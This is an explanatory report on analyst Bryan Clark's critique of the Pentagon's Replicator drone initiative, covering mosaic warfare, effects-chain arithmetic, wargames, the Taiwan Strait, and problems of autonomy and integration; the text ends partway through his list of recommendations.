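# Bryan Clark on the Pentagon's Replicator initiative and attritable autonomous systems

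## What Replicator was, and the ideas Clark brought to it

Replicator was a US Department of Defense initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable uncrewed vehicles within two years, mainly to deter China from war in the western Pacific. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023. Seven weeks later, a House of Representatives subcommittee asked three outside analysts whether it could work. One was Bryan Clark, a retired Navy submariner at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Clark backed the effort but thought Hicks had given it the wrong objective. His reasoning is hard to follow without knowing the theory of war behind it, which he and several colleagues had been developing since at least 2019.

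### The two speeches

Hicks announced Replicator to defense contractors in a keynote titled "The Urgency to Innovate", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023). The target was "multiple thousands" of attritable (roughly, cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems in several domains, the military's word for air, land, sea, undersea and space. Hicks allowed 18 to 24 months, which put the deadline between February and August 2025. By the end of that period, the Pentagon seems to have fielded hundreds, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

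Replicator's stated purpose was to offset China's numbers. TWZ (2023), a defense news site, quoted Hicks as saying that China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, more missiles and more people. The United States would answer "with mass of our own" that would be harder to plan for and hit. American forces would keep their large and expensive ships and aircraft and add platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Clark's main disagreement with the plan became whether to pursue mass at all.

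Hicks gave a second speech on 6 September, at a conference run by the trade newspaper *Defense News*. Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall in *Move Fast and Scale* that there was a second speech because the first draft had grown too long. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter, and their history of the initiative, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the two speeches as one announcement. In the second, Hicks said that Replicator was not a new program of record (a line in the budget with its own money and managers), that it would create no new bureaucracy, and that the department would request no new money for it in fiscal 2024. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), her examples included floating, solar-powered pods of sensors, ground vehicles that scout ahead or carry supplies, satellites launched scores at a time, and groups of aircraft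 flying at many altitudes. These were only illustrations, and Hicks named no system that the Pentagon had decided to buy. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, noted that at first the department would speed up projects the services already had rather than begin new ones.

The name referred both to the vehicles Hicks wanted to replicate and to the method of getting them quickly, which she wanted the department to reuse for other equipment. The obstacle was what Pentagon officials call the valley of death, the gap between a working prototype and large-scale production, where promising technology tends to run out of money or sponsors. Hicks and Sherman took both encouragement and a warning from the Iraq war. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates had forced through the purchase of tens of thousands of mine-resistant trucks, by his own account without the support of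 a single senior official, and the trucks saved lives. But Gates had an almost unlimited budget and a product that was ready to build, and the department returned to its usual pace afterwards. Hicks wanted a change that would outlast the person who ordered it, and this shaped how the work was divided.

### Who did what, and with what money

There was no Replicator office. The work began with the combatant commanders, who command US forces in a region or function, stating the operational problems they needed to solve. The most important input came from Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which would fight any war with China and had already put attritable autonomous systems at the top of a list of things it wanted sooner.

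The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group then chose among the problems. Hicks chaired it jointly with Admiral Christopher Grady, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it met every quarter. Under its charter, the group would work on one operational gap at a time, for 18 months each. The gap had to concern the services jointly and be closing too slowly, the need had to fall within a single multiyear budget-planning cycle, and commercial technology had to offer a possible shortcut. The charter was circulated in the department for agreement before the launch, but it left out the name Replicator and the choice of attritable autonomy as the first subject, because Hicks had seen other leaders' plans watered down in coordination and preferred to announce first.

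The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps nominated the systems and ran the programs through their own acquisition officials. This was partly a concession to Senate appropriators, who wanted purchasing authority to stay with the services, and partly because Hicks thought a centralized effort would not change the services' habits. It also made the services responsible for getting the vehicles to work together, which Clark thought was a serious weakness.

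The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office for adopting commercial technology, coordinated Replicator. Hicks called it the "engine room". Its director, Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, chaired a working group that met about once a month to clear obstacles between the quarterly meetings. At the steering group's first meeting, on 28 September 2023, some service leaders asked for more market research, while several commands brought lists of systems they had already tried. The department would normally take one to two years to confirm a need and match a system to it, with each office passing papers to the next. Hicks wanted this done by December, and met that deadline by putting the offices on the same secure call. She approved the first group of systems shortly before Christmas.

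Clark gave a different account in the House Armed Services Committee hearing record, *Can It Work?* (2024), where he says that DIU would buy the vehicles and hand them to the services, which would then have to integrate them. Hicks and Sherman reject the idea that DIU was in charge of attritable autonomy. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because DIU did solicit new systems from industry and had its own money that it could spend on procurement. DIU's November 2023 announcement, *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023), promised companies a formal call for proposals on uncrewed systems that December. But Hicks and Sherman had firsthand knowledge of who ran the programs, so their account is safer to rely on.

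The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million on Replicator in each of two years. Hicks's team had to find the first $500 million without a new appropriation, since the department had already sent Congress its budget for fiscal 2024. The team planned to use existing lines in the 2023 and 2024 budgets or to reprogram funds, which means moving money from one approved purpose to another and requires Congress's consent above a set threshold. The second $500 million would go into the fiscal 2025 budget request, which the department was still writing. Senate appropriators had warned in July 2023 against giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the normal budget cycle, so the plan used only powers the department already had.

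### Uncrewed, attritable, autonomous

Hicks's phrase "attritable autonomous systems" combines two properties and implies a third, that the vehicles are uncrewed. People often use "attritable," "autonomous" and "uncrewed" interchangeably, but much of Clark's argument depends on distinguishing them.

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no human on board. Military forces operate these systems by remote control, semi-autonomously or autonomously (Hinote and Ryan, 2024). Clark uses the term broadly, to include satellites and long-range missiles, which are uncrewed vehicles on one-way trips.

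An attritable system is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it on a dangerous mission, and capable enough to be worth sending. No fixed price defines the category. TWZ noted that the Air Force had begun to prefer the term "affordable mass" because "attritable" suggested an eagerness to lose aircraft that it might want back. One service leader at the September meeting asked for a clear definition, worried that a loose one would conflict with the service's other plans.

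In written testimony for the October hearing, Clark (2023) defined autonomy as the degree to which a system can govern itself, or operate without outside support, in carrying out a task or function. By that definition, it makes little sense to call a vehicle autonomous without specifying the task and how long the vehicle can do it alone. Clark thought the popular label "autonomous" was an overstatement because uncrewed systems rely on other parts of the force for things like navigation and supply.

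The Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel shows that a system described as uncrewed may be neither attritable nor highly autonomous. The Navy conceived it as an uncrewed ship that would carry extra missiles on deployments lasting months. It would have cost nearly $300 million a ship, a third of the price of the Navy's new frigate, according to an article by Clark and Dan Patt on the Hudson Institute website. Replicator's two-year budget would have bought only three, so the ship was too expensive to be attritable. The Navy came to describe it as semi-autonomous and planned to keep operators aboard most of the time, so even "uncrewed" was only loosely accurate.

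### Clark's earlier work

Clark served in submarines as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, spent years on the Navy's headquarters staff, and was special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. From 2013 to 2019 Clark worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank, leading studies of new technology and future war for Pentagon offices. Clark's official Hudson Institute biography, *Bryan Clark*, lists autonomous systems and electronic warfare among Clark's specialties. Clark directs Hudson's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. The advisers Hudson announced at the center's launch included Christian Brose of Anduril, a company that sells autonomous systems to the Pentagon and stood to gain from a larger market for them. This connection does not obviously tilt Clark's argument, much of which is against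 buying vehicles just to have more of them.

Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) criticized the sponsors of the Obama administration's "Third Offset Strategy", a push for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, for not considering how the technology might change the way forces fight. Their example was Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to interpret surveillance images. Analysts worked faster and more accurately, but commanders planned missions as before.

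Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) proposed the alternative a year later in *Mosaic Warfare*, a CSBA study. They doubted that the United States could regain superiority over China and Russia by improving its present forces and slightly varying its tactics. Mosaic warfare means building a force from many small, specialized units that commanders can combine and recombine like tiles. A modern warship, by contrast, carries sensors, commanders and weapons in one hull, so they have to move together.

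An effects chain runs from a sensor, through a commander, to a weapon or a jammer. A force with three sensors, two command posts and four weapons, all separate and all able to work with one another, can form 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 different chains. One more sensor brings the total to 32, so for the price of a single cheap vehicle, the United States gives an enemy eight more possibilities to prepare for. If the new sensor cannot pass its data to anyone, however, it adds no chains.

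Clark wants such a force for decision-centric warfare, which means seeking advantage by making better and faster decisions than the enemy and by making the enemy's decisions harder. According to a paper published by NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, the side with more courses of action open to it has an "optionality advantage" and is more likely to confront its opponent with a set of dilemmas the opponent cannot solve. Destroying enemy forces still matters in this approach, but commanders no longer treat it as the main route to victory.

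Walton, a Hudson colleague of Clark's, acknowledges in a set of briefing slides that a decision-centric approach gives up some efficiency to keep options open, and may deliver less precise capabilities than a force designed around one well-understood problem. The approach is a bet that planners will misjudge the problem, in which case an adaptable force does better than one designed for the wrong war.

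By 2021 Clark, Patt and Walton had turned to how the Pentagon might get such a force. The Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare* calls for software to help commanders reassemble their units, and for equipment whose features, even its radio signals, sensor packages and warheads, can be changed to suit a mission. It argues that the Pentagon is badly placed to supply this variety because the department bases its requirements and budgets on long-range forecasts and buys from a centralized industry. Clark and Patt call the remedy mission integration, which means combining existing systems to solve a commander's current problem.

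These ideas gave Clark a reason to welcome Replicator, because a mosaic force needs many small units and Hicks proposed to buy thousands. They also meant he would judge the program by more than the number of vehicles delivered.

### Where Clark set out his views on Replicator

Five texts, some written with Patt, contain Clark's views on Replicator and the study those views draw on most directly.

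- 2023: Patt and Clark, in *Unalone and Unafraid*, a Hudson study, set out a six-part process of mission integration, with the US Navy as the worked example. It deals with uncrewed systems in general.
- Soon after 28 August 2023: the article on the Hudson website applied the study, which the two still called new, to Hicks's announcement.
- 14 October 2023: Clark's written testimony to the House subcommittee gave the fullest version of the case, with recommendations to Congress and the Pentagon.
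- 19 October 2023: Clark gave oral testimony beside William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security.
- 2024: Clark sent written answers to questions from Representative Richard McCormick, which the House Armed Services Committee printed with the hearing. The year follows from a footnote in which Clark cites a Hudson study of 2024.

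Parts of the argument predate the initiative. Several footnotes in Clark's written testimony, including the one on the meaning of "autonomous", list an access date of 15 July 2023, six weeks before Hicks's first speech. Clark had finished everything except the answers to McCormick before Hicks approved any systems in December 2023. There was no list of vehicles yet, so his criticisms that autumn concern Replicator's stated aims and organization.

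## Clark's case for adaptability over mass

In written testimony to the House subcommittee, Clark (2023) argued that the Chinese military can field targets more cheaply, and in greater numbers, than US forces can produce successful shots at them. The fighting would probably take place near China, which has no worldwide commitments to draw its forces away and can build them with the United States in mind. A Pentagon that competed only on mass would therefore be "perpetually playing catch-up".

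Hitting a target costs more than a single weapon, because not every weapon gets through. If a missile costs $1 million and one in four reaches its target, each hit costs $4 million, not counting the cost of moving the missiles across the Pacific. China gains from the exchange whenever the target cost it less than that. These figures are illustrative. Clark gave none, and supported the claim with an earlier Hudson study he wrote with Patt. The claim seems right for decoys, small boats and drones, but weaker for the large transports that an invasion of Taiwan would need.

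Hicks and Sherman write that attritable systems could also "help bend the cost curve to America's advantage". A cheap drone is a less expensive weapon and is hardly worth a missile to shoot down. But China can use cheap drones too, and by Hicks and Sherman's own account a Chinese company, DJI, had all but cornered the commercial market for small drones. So Clark's premise is compatible with buying cheap drones, but it is a reason not to expect to win by having more of them than China.

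### System destruction warfare

Clark also doubts mass because he thinks it would leave China's plan of attack intact. The Chinese military studies the systems of systems that US forces are likely to use, looks for weak links, and then buys weapons to break them. Clark took his account of this approach, called system destruction warfare, from a 2018 study by Jeffrey Engstrom of the research organization RAND. For example, China has a range of electronic warfare equipment that targets important American networks.

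The approach works best against a predictable opponent. Crewed American ships and aircraft move in standard formations because they need supplies and protection, and they follow settled doctrine because that makes training easier. Chinese planners can study those formations years before a war and prepare for them.

This is why Clark disliked how the services planned to use uncrewed systems. The Air Force wanted drones that would accompany its fighters, and the Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel was to support its crewed ships. Both extend the reach of crewed units and operate in much the same way. A thousand more of them would force China to buy more of the countermeasures it already has, but no new kinds. In the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Clark applied the same reasoning to long-range missiles. He wanted the Pentagon to keep buying them at the maximum rate, but China had already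 planned for them, so more missiles would improve the current way of fighting without giving China a new problem.

The alternative is a force that can change its combinations of units faster than China can prepare for them. In their 2020 mosaic study, Clark and his colleagues imagined an enemy that plans to keep American strike aircraft away by firing ballistic missiles at aircraft carriers. A more divided force could make the same strikes with uncrewed aircraft and with missiles launched from submarines and uncrewed ships. The enemy's ballistic missiles would still work, but they would no longer prevent the attack. The enemy would have to buy defenses against all the other combinations too, or risk meeting one it had not prepared for.

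They thought such a force might also be better at deterring a war. An opponent that expects a contest of attrition can keep adding forces until it feels confident enough to attack, but it is harder to know what to add against a force that keeps changing. This is plausible, but the opponent also has to know that the force can change. Scharre told the hearing that the Pentagon should conceal many capabilities and demonstrate others. Clark accepted that Hicks's announcement alone might shake Chinese confidence a little, but he expected the effect to fade unless real and continuing changes followed. He did not think it would be enough to send out uncrewed boats that "do the same thing year after year."

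### How many combinations are there?

Clark and colleagues proposed measuring a force's complexity by counting the ways its units can combine into effects chains. The table shows how much this count depends on communications in another small imaginary force.

| Illustrative force | Calculation | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sensors, 2 command nodes and 3 weapons, all compatible | 4 × 2 × 3 | 24 |
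| The same force with a fifth compatible sensor | 5 × 2 × 3 | 30 |
| The fifth sensor can reach only one command node | 24 + (1 × 1 × 3) | 27 |
| All five sensors are compatible, but jamming cuts off one command node | 5 × 1 × 3 | 15 |

Because the number of chains depends on multiplying the numbers of each type of unit, losing one connection can remove many chains, just as adding a unit can create many. Adding a fifth sensor creates six chains, while jamming one command node removes fifteen.

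Clark and colleagues expected commanders to lose contact with part of their forces because of jamming, incompatible equipment or natural interference. They proposed using software to divide the force into cells, with each commander controlling the units they could still contact. This keeps some chains working, but fewer than before. If the original force splits into one cell with two sensors, a command node and two weapons, and another with two sensors, a command node and one weapon, only six of the 24 chains remain.

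The count also treats all chains as equally useful, but some will pair a sensor with a weapon that cannot attack what the sensor finds. And if the fifth sensor is a copy of the fourth, the total still rises to 30, although a jammer that defeats one copy will probably defeat both. Copies let a force absorb losses, while new kinds of unit make the enemy find new countermeasures. Clark's testimony is mainly about the second benefit, but a target set in thousands of vehicles measures only the first.

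### The 2020 wargames

Clark and colleagues tested these ideas in three wargames at CSBA. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had put forward the mosaic warfare concept, sponsored the study. The games were set in about 2035, and none dealt with Taiwan. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and most demanding, they attacked enemy sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

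Each game had two American teams. The traditional team used the force the Pentagon then expected to have, and planned much as a military staff does today. The mosaic team had smaller and more specialized units, which it shared among three planning cells. Its commanders typed in the tasks they wanted done. Software then matched units to tasks in a kind of auction, as a ride-sharing service matches drivers to passengers, and offered the commanders three plans to choose from.

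The two forces were about equal in total capability and capacity. The comparison suits Clark's argument well because it tests the effect of rearranging a force without increasing its size. However, the mosaic team also had the planning software and more people, so the results cannot separate the benefit of smaller units from that of faster planning or extra staff.

Clark and colleagues had five hypotheses. They expected players to come to trust the software, and they expected the mosaic force to present the enemy with more complex combinations, carry out more actions at once, decide faster, and let commanders follow their own strategy more closely. They found evidence for many of these benefits, "with significant caveats".

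Players quickly accepted the software and most of its plans, including some with unfamiliar combinations of units, but this result on trust has caveats. A commander who rejected a plan could not write another, only change the instructions and run the software again. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that the software was a much simplified stand-in and that players tended to accept its plans without much analysis. Those who did question an unusual plan wanted to know what each unit was for, which the software could not explain.

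A more serious limitation is that nobody played the enemy. The organizers scripted the enemy's moves and decided whether to change them in response to the American teams. The games could therefore show how many options the Americans had and how quickly they acted, but not whether a Chinese commander would become confused or make worse decisions as a result. Clark's preference for adaptability depends heavily on that effect. The games also assumed that engineers had solved the main technical problems. There was some enemy jamming, but all the mosaic units could work with one another, so the situation in the third row of the table above could not occur.

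The games are weak evidence that a mosaic force would beat China. At best, they suggest that officers could use such a force if someone built the tools for it.

### Three kinds of drone in the Taiwan Strait

In his written answers to McCormick after the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Clark gave a more concrete example, that of slowing or disrupting a Chinese landing on Taiwan. Each kind of drone, used alone, has an obvious weakness. The invaders could sweep undersea drones as they would sweep mines, and could destroy surface drones with guns. Small aerial drones would probably do little damage to a large troop transport.

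Together, the drones would require several countermeasures at once. They would slow the fleet and make it switch on its defenses, including radars, whose signals American and allied forces can detect. Long-range anti-ship missiles could then find the ships more easily. Even a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone is useful, because it can provoke a radar operator into giving away a ship's position. A captain who keeps the radar off avoids this but is less likely to see the drones.

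Clark connected this to the idea of Admiral Samuel Paparo, who later became head of INDOPACOM, to use uncrewed systems to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invasion force. Asked how he would stop an invasion as secretary of defense, Clark proposed filling the strait with uncrewed systems to delay the invading ships, then destroying the ships with missiles before they could land troops. He thought it feasible to position the drones beforehand in the northern Philippines, in Japan's southern islands or on Taiwan.

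The example makes a good case for buying a mixture of drones, but it is less helpful on how large the mixture has to be, since Clark gave no numbers and cited no simulation. A hellscape needs mass as well as variety, because an invasion fleet could bring minesweepers, guns and air defenses together, and a handful of each kind of drone would hardly delay it. Clark's own plan began with money to "rapidly buy a bunch of unmanned systems".

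### Scharre and the lessons of Ukraine

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued for mass at the same hearing. His written testimony, CNAS's *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), describes a "death spiral" in which American ships and aircraft become more expensive and the Pentagon buys fewer of them, leaving a force that is capable but too small for a war with China. Scharre wanted to keep aircraft carriers and stealth bombers and add large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, which he considered necessary to win.

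Clark's main evidence came from Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, had estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine could keep fighting because it replaced them with cheap commercial models. Russia benefited from low prices too. Its Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone cost about $100,000, and Ukrainian defenders often let it pass because they could not spare the missiles. With so many drones overhead, both armies found it harder to gather forces for a surprise attack.

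At Ukraine's rate of loss, a stock of 3,000 drones would last nine days. Scharre told Representative Seth Moulton that Ukraine was regularly fielding tens of thousands, and that Replicator did not even aim for that many. The comparison is rough because many of Ukraine's drones are small and fly short distances, whereas Clark thought the Pentagon should encourage American companies to build larger models than DJI's hobby drones. Still, a single purchase of several thousand might not last long in a major war.

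Clark drew a different lesson from the same war, telling Moulton that Ukraine's success came from how its forces organized their drones, timed their operations and changed their tactics, "rather than just throwing a bunch of, you know, mass at the wall". In his written testimony he went further and said that adaptability, rather than mass, was Ukraine's goal in fielding uncrewed systems, citing only an NPR radio report.

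Neither witness had evidence that could settle the question. A monthly loss figure shows how many drones an army uses up but gives little indication of what they achieved. Clark offered no case in which clever use had succeeded without a large supply, and in Ukraine the two seem to go together. Scharre told the hearing that Ukraine gave soldiers and developers a lot of freedom to experiment and ended up with a varied fleet that was hard to maintain. The maintenance mattered less because the drones were cheap and soon lost. Clark told another member that commercial drones had become useful partly because an army could get large numbers of them quickly.

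Scharre and Clark also emphasize different aspects of the Second World War. Scharre pointed out that Allied factories, at their peak, built more than three and a half times as many tanks and aircraft as the Axis. Clark and colleagues had studied the contests between Allied bombers and German air defenses and between German submarines and Allied convoys, and concluded that the Allies gained most by using deception, jamming and suppression to keep German fighters and submarines from reaching their targets in time. German losses alone were too small to stop operations. Both accounts can be true, and the Allies' larger output probably made it easier for them to experiment.

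### Numbers and purpose

Little of this dispute is about whether to buy thousands of drones. Clark titled one section of his written testimony "Replicator should pursue adaptability, not mass", but at the hearing he mostly objected to "mass alone", a much milder position that is closer to his other work. Patt and Clark state that the resilience and adaptability of uncrewed systems depend on scale, because a small fleet cannot serve several effects chains at once or keep up a long campaign. In an article on the Hudson Institute website, they report general agreement that building thousands of drones "makes sense", and blame a lack of both variety and quantity for limiting what American commanders can try. The phrase "heterogeneity at scale", from the Hudson Institute's 2021 study of decision-centric warfare, describes what Clark wanted well.

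Hicks was not defending mass alone either. Hicks and Sherman wrote in 2026 that people were wrong to think she expected "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons, to be enough to defeat China. They had an interest in answering the critics, but Hicks had already told reporters in November 2023 that the drones would complement long-range missiles and could not replace them. In her first speeches, she also mentioned the creativity of American troops, which Clark praised. Even so, the Pentagon could meet her numerical target with several unrelated fleets, so Clark had reason to worry about what officials would count as success.

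Clark and Scharre disagree mainly about what the drones are for, and the answer would affect what the Pentagon buys. Suppose it can afford either 4,000 drones of one type or 1,000 of each of three types, with the rest of the money going to the software that connects them. Scharre's argument supports the first option if the main danger is running out. Clark's supports the second, because China would have more to prepare for. Clark also complained that little analysis lay behind Replicator's early choices. He preferred the method of the Australian defense department, a Hudson client, which looked for gaps to fill and also for new ways to create problems for an enemy.

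Clark never said how many drones an adaptable force needs. Without an estimate of that minimum, the Pentagon cannot use his argument to decide when to spend on variety instead of more drones.

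## Limits of autonomy and the problem of integration

Buying several kinds of drone gives a commander more options only if the drones can do their jobs and pass information to one another. Clark expected problems with both, because he thought the Pentagon kept asking uncrewed vehicles to do more alone than they could and that nobody in the department was responsible for connecting them.

### Complexity and time

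Clark's objection to the word "autonomous" was partly a matter of degree. Crewed ships and aircraft also rely on other forces for support, but usually less than uncrewed ones do. A sailor can repair a pump or work out what an odd radar contact is, while an uncrewed ship has to call for help or continue with the problem unresolved.

A chart in Clark's written testimony plots complexity, roughly the number of things a vehicle has to control, against the time it must operate without human help. A land mine can wait about 50 years because it responds only to contact. A torpedo performs a much harder task, but only for a short time. Existing technology can manage either kind of job, but in Clark's view it cannot manage tasks that are both complex and long, which several of the Pentagon's best-known programs required.

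The longer a ship operates without help, the more likely it is to meet a problem its software cannot handle. Suppose the chance of this is 1 percent each day. The ship then has a 98 percent chance of getting through two days without help, but only about a 40 percent chance of getting through 90. To make the 90-day voyage as safe as the two-day one, engineers would have to make such problems about 45 times rarer. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why requiring months of independent operation can lead to years of research.

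The Pentagon can make existing vehicles usable by giving them simpler tasks or by shortening the time they must operate on their own. The Air Force wanted drones that could evade defenses and deliver weapons in heavily defended areas, but the same drones would need much less sophistication if they only jammed enemy equipment. For the Navy's large uncrewed missile ship, Clark proposed letting people go aboard and take over, so that the ship would have to run itself only for short periods. But a ship that carries people needs living quarters and puts a crew back in danger, which removes much of the reason for building an uncrewed one.

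The services often made such cuts anyway, but late. In their article on the Hudson Institute website, Clark and Patt describe how the Navy planned months-long patrols for Orca, a very large undersea drone, then settled for shorter minelaying trips after finding that the patrols would need extensive human support. Clark and Patt wanted the Pentagon to assume from the start that operators would make up for what the vehicles could not do.

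Clark used driverless cars as a civilian example, writing in 2023 that they could not run for long without an operator stepping in and could manage only short trips in well-mapped places such as city centers. His evidence was weak even then, because the article he cited was about crashes involving driver-assistance technology. By late 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was carrying passengers in several American cities without human drivers, and it reported a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers had. Its cars still operated only in areas the company had mapped, as Clark had expected.

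Clark's advice that the Pentagon give each vehicle one achievable job first and add others later has held up better. He noted that at least ten companies trying to build cars that could drive anywhere had failed or been sold, while driver assistance had become a market worth almost $50 billion a year. Apple had likewise designed the first iPhone to play music, browse the web and make calls, and the hundreds of other uses came later.

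### Simple robots in a redesigned warehouse

A parcel company that wants robots in its warehouse can build machines that walk to a shelf, recognize an item, pick it up and carry it away, as a worker does. Or it can buy simple carts that already work and have a central computer send them to fetch whole shelves, while a person stays in one place and picks out the items. People can easily recognize and grip objects of different sizes, which is hard for robots.

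Clark argued that the second design is also cheaper to expand. A company with human-like robots has to double their number to double its output. If human workers spend half their time walking, carts that bring the shelves to them could double output without more workers. The company gets that saving only once, but Clark expected it to keep finding other tasks to hand over as new machines became available. He pointed out that in the ten years to 2023 nobody had found a viable market for a robot that both moved and picked things up, although simpler moving robots had sold.

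Clark compared the Air Force's drones and the Navy's missile ship to human-like robots, because the services wanted them to match crewed aircraft and ships in endurance, speed and the ability to survive threats. He preferred to change how US forces fight to suit the vehicles already on sale.

The comparison is imperfect because a warehouse owner controls the building and has no enemy trying to jam the carts. Clark's answer to the limits of autonomy also makes integration more important, since simple vehicles depend more on their links to other units than a self-contained ship does. Patt and Clark acknowledge that this could worsen the military's long-standing trouble in combining its forces.

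### From a commander's problem to a working combination

Clark divided mission integration into six functions, and his diagrams apply them to hunting a submarine.

1. A commander states a problem. Here, enemy submarines are passing through an area that the commander wants to deny them.
2. Analysts look for combinations of equipment that might solve it and compare them in simulations. In one, a listening device on the seabed detects the submarine. An MQ-9B drone drops sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, to track it, and uncrewed ships towing sonar follow it. The crew of a P-8A patrol aircraft direct the hunt and can attack with a torpedo. Another version uses small uncrewed boats to find the submarine.
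3. Someone sets priorities and provides the money, depending on how urgent the problem is and how promising the solution looks. Clark thought this function was largely missing. Some offices could do it within a single service, but none managed it for the whole department.
4. The people running the experiment put together a prototype and try it. Civilian ships or aircraft can stand in for military ones, and programmers can make temporary changes to one vehicle's software without altering the rest of the fleet. Clark complained that some existing experiments tested only a new piece of equipment, when the point was to test the whole combination.
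5. Programmers connect the software of a successful prototype, so that the sonobuoys' information reaches the aircraft and ships without a person relaying it.
6. The commander's forces try the combination in the field, and the commander accepts it or asks for changes. The department then buys whatever is missing in useful numbers.

In practice the functions overlap. For example, if programmers find one drone very hard to connect, the analysts can look for another. The study by Patt and Clark used a slightly different order, with money fifth. Moving money ahead of the experiments makes sense if the main obstacle is that nobody pays for integration.

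Clark gave no results from a real hunt using this combination, so his example illustrates the process but does not show that it works. He did cite Navy experiments in the Persian Gulf and with the Third Fleet as similar efforts already under way.

### Where the iPhone comparison breaks down

The fifth function is probably the hardest technically. Clark's model for it was Apple, which owns the iPhone's operating system, iOS, and publishes the interfaces that other companies' apps use to exchange data with iOS. Developers must show that their apps work securely with iOS before Apple approves them. Clark wanted the government to own the equivalent interfaces for drones.

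In written answers printed with the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Clark described two layers of software. Each vehicle would have its own programs to steer, operate its sensors and recognize targets. A shared layer above them would plan missions and direct the group. Different companies could write and update the two layers separately, as long as both worked with the government's interfaces. This would also ease disputes over intellectual property, because a company could keep its code private.

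Clark acknowledged that the Pentagon's task was much harder than Apple's. Apple had to support about a dozen versions of the iPhone, while the US military might need to connect tens of thousands of existing systems and crewed platforms to hundreds of new uncrewed ones, with problems of data, radio compatibility and security at every step.

Clark criticized the strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, because it assumed that all these systems would eventually have to work together. With 20,000 systems, there are about 200 million possible pairs, while a submarine hunt with six kinds of equipment has only 15. A common standard would spare engineers from building every link separately, but they would still have to adapt all 20,000 systems to it, and Clark expected software to change faster than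 the standards. He favored connecting only the combinations that had proved useful against a current problem.

Connecting only combinations the Pentagon has already tried is a sensible way to save work, but it fits poorly with Clark's case for adaptability. Commanders would have less freedom to improvise in a war, and China could study the combinations beforehand. In *Emerging Technology Horizons*, Clark and Miles propose making new links when they are needed, which would partly solve the problem. A tool called STITCHES, which grew out of DARPA research, lets systems with different data formats exchange information without first adopting a common standard. Engineers have used it to connect the F-35 fighter's radar to target-recognition software. That is encouraging, but connecting thousands of drones while an enemy jams them would be much harder.

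### Human decisions on lethal force

Clark told a House Armed Services Committee hearing that the Pentagon's new rules on autonomous weapons would require complicated command and control, because commanders and operators would need a chance to decide whether a system should use lethal force. He said this was "not trivial" and expected the software work to continue after the drones were in service.

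The requirement limits how far the Pentagon can simplify an armed vehicle. A land mine needs no communications, but it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. An armed drone that waits for permission needs a working link at the moment of attack, when the enemy has most reason to jam it. Clark and his colleagues had proposed letting each commander control whatever units remained in contact, but some drones might be out of contact with every commander, and Clark gave the subcommittee no rule for those. Unarmed jobs such as jamming and scouting avoid much of this difficulty, which is another reason to start with them.

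### Who should connect the vehicles?

Clark objected that the planned handoff from DIU left integration to the services, which had a poor record of working with one another. Someone would also have to maintain the links each time tactics changed. He told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that DIU was mainly a procurement agency and unsuited to the task. In his later written answers, he added that DIU had not addressed how it would support the new vehicles, and that handing them to the services risked creating disconnected units.

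A House panel shared the general concern in 2023, warning that the Pentagon might not be on track for the integration JADC2 needed, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD might not be on track to enable joint integration 'urgently required'*. The services had more control over Replicator than Clark supposed, but this hardly weakens his complaint, because it gave them even more of the responsibility.

Hicks had reasons for leaving the services in charge. Hicks and Sherman recall that Gates had used a central task force to get more surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan. Congressional appropriators disliked that its funding bypassed the usual budget process, so Gates changed its name and structure several times to reduce their resistance. Hicks and Sherman thought the task force made little lasting change to the services' own program offices. They also blamed delays on the number of approvals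 a program needed, since many offices could stop it and none could push it through alone. DIU's job was to bring those offices together.

These are good reasons for having the services buy the drones, but less convincing reasons for leaving integration to them, because the Air Force has little incentive to pay for software that mainly helps the Navy.

Greenwalt thought the main obstacle was the Pentagon's way of buying things. He told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that a major program took almost eight years to get approval and money, on top of an average of 11 years from its start to first use. Replicator would fail, he said, unless the department took it outside the normal acquisition and budget rules. Congress had already provided ways to do this, including a flexible contract called an "other transaction", which officials could sign in perhaps 30 days without protests from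 losing bidders. But older bureaucratic rules had returned, and the Pentagon seldom used these powers on a large scale.

Greenwalt's diagnosis is compatible with Clark's, since quick contracts would deliver drones sooner but would not connect them. To connect them, Greenwalt suggested a neutral integrator with no hardware or software of its own to sell. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had once used such an integrator. Greenwalt's wish to escape the normal rules was harder to reconcile with Hicks's approach, which depended on assuring Senate appropriators that she would work within them.

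### Clark's proposed offices and managers

Clark made four recommendations to Congress and the Pentagon:

- Make Replicator a formal process that carries out the six functions.
- Give that process its own sources of money.
- Appoint program managers to pay for analysis, prototypes and the first purchases.
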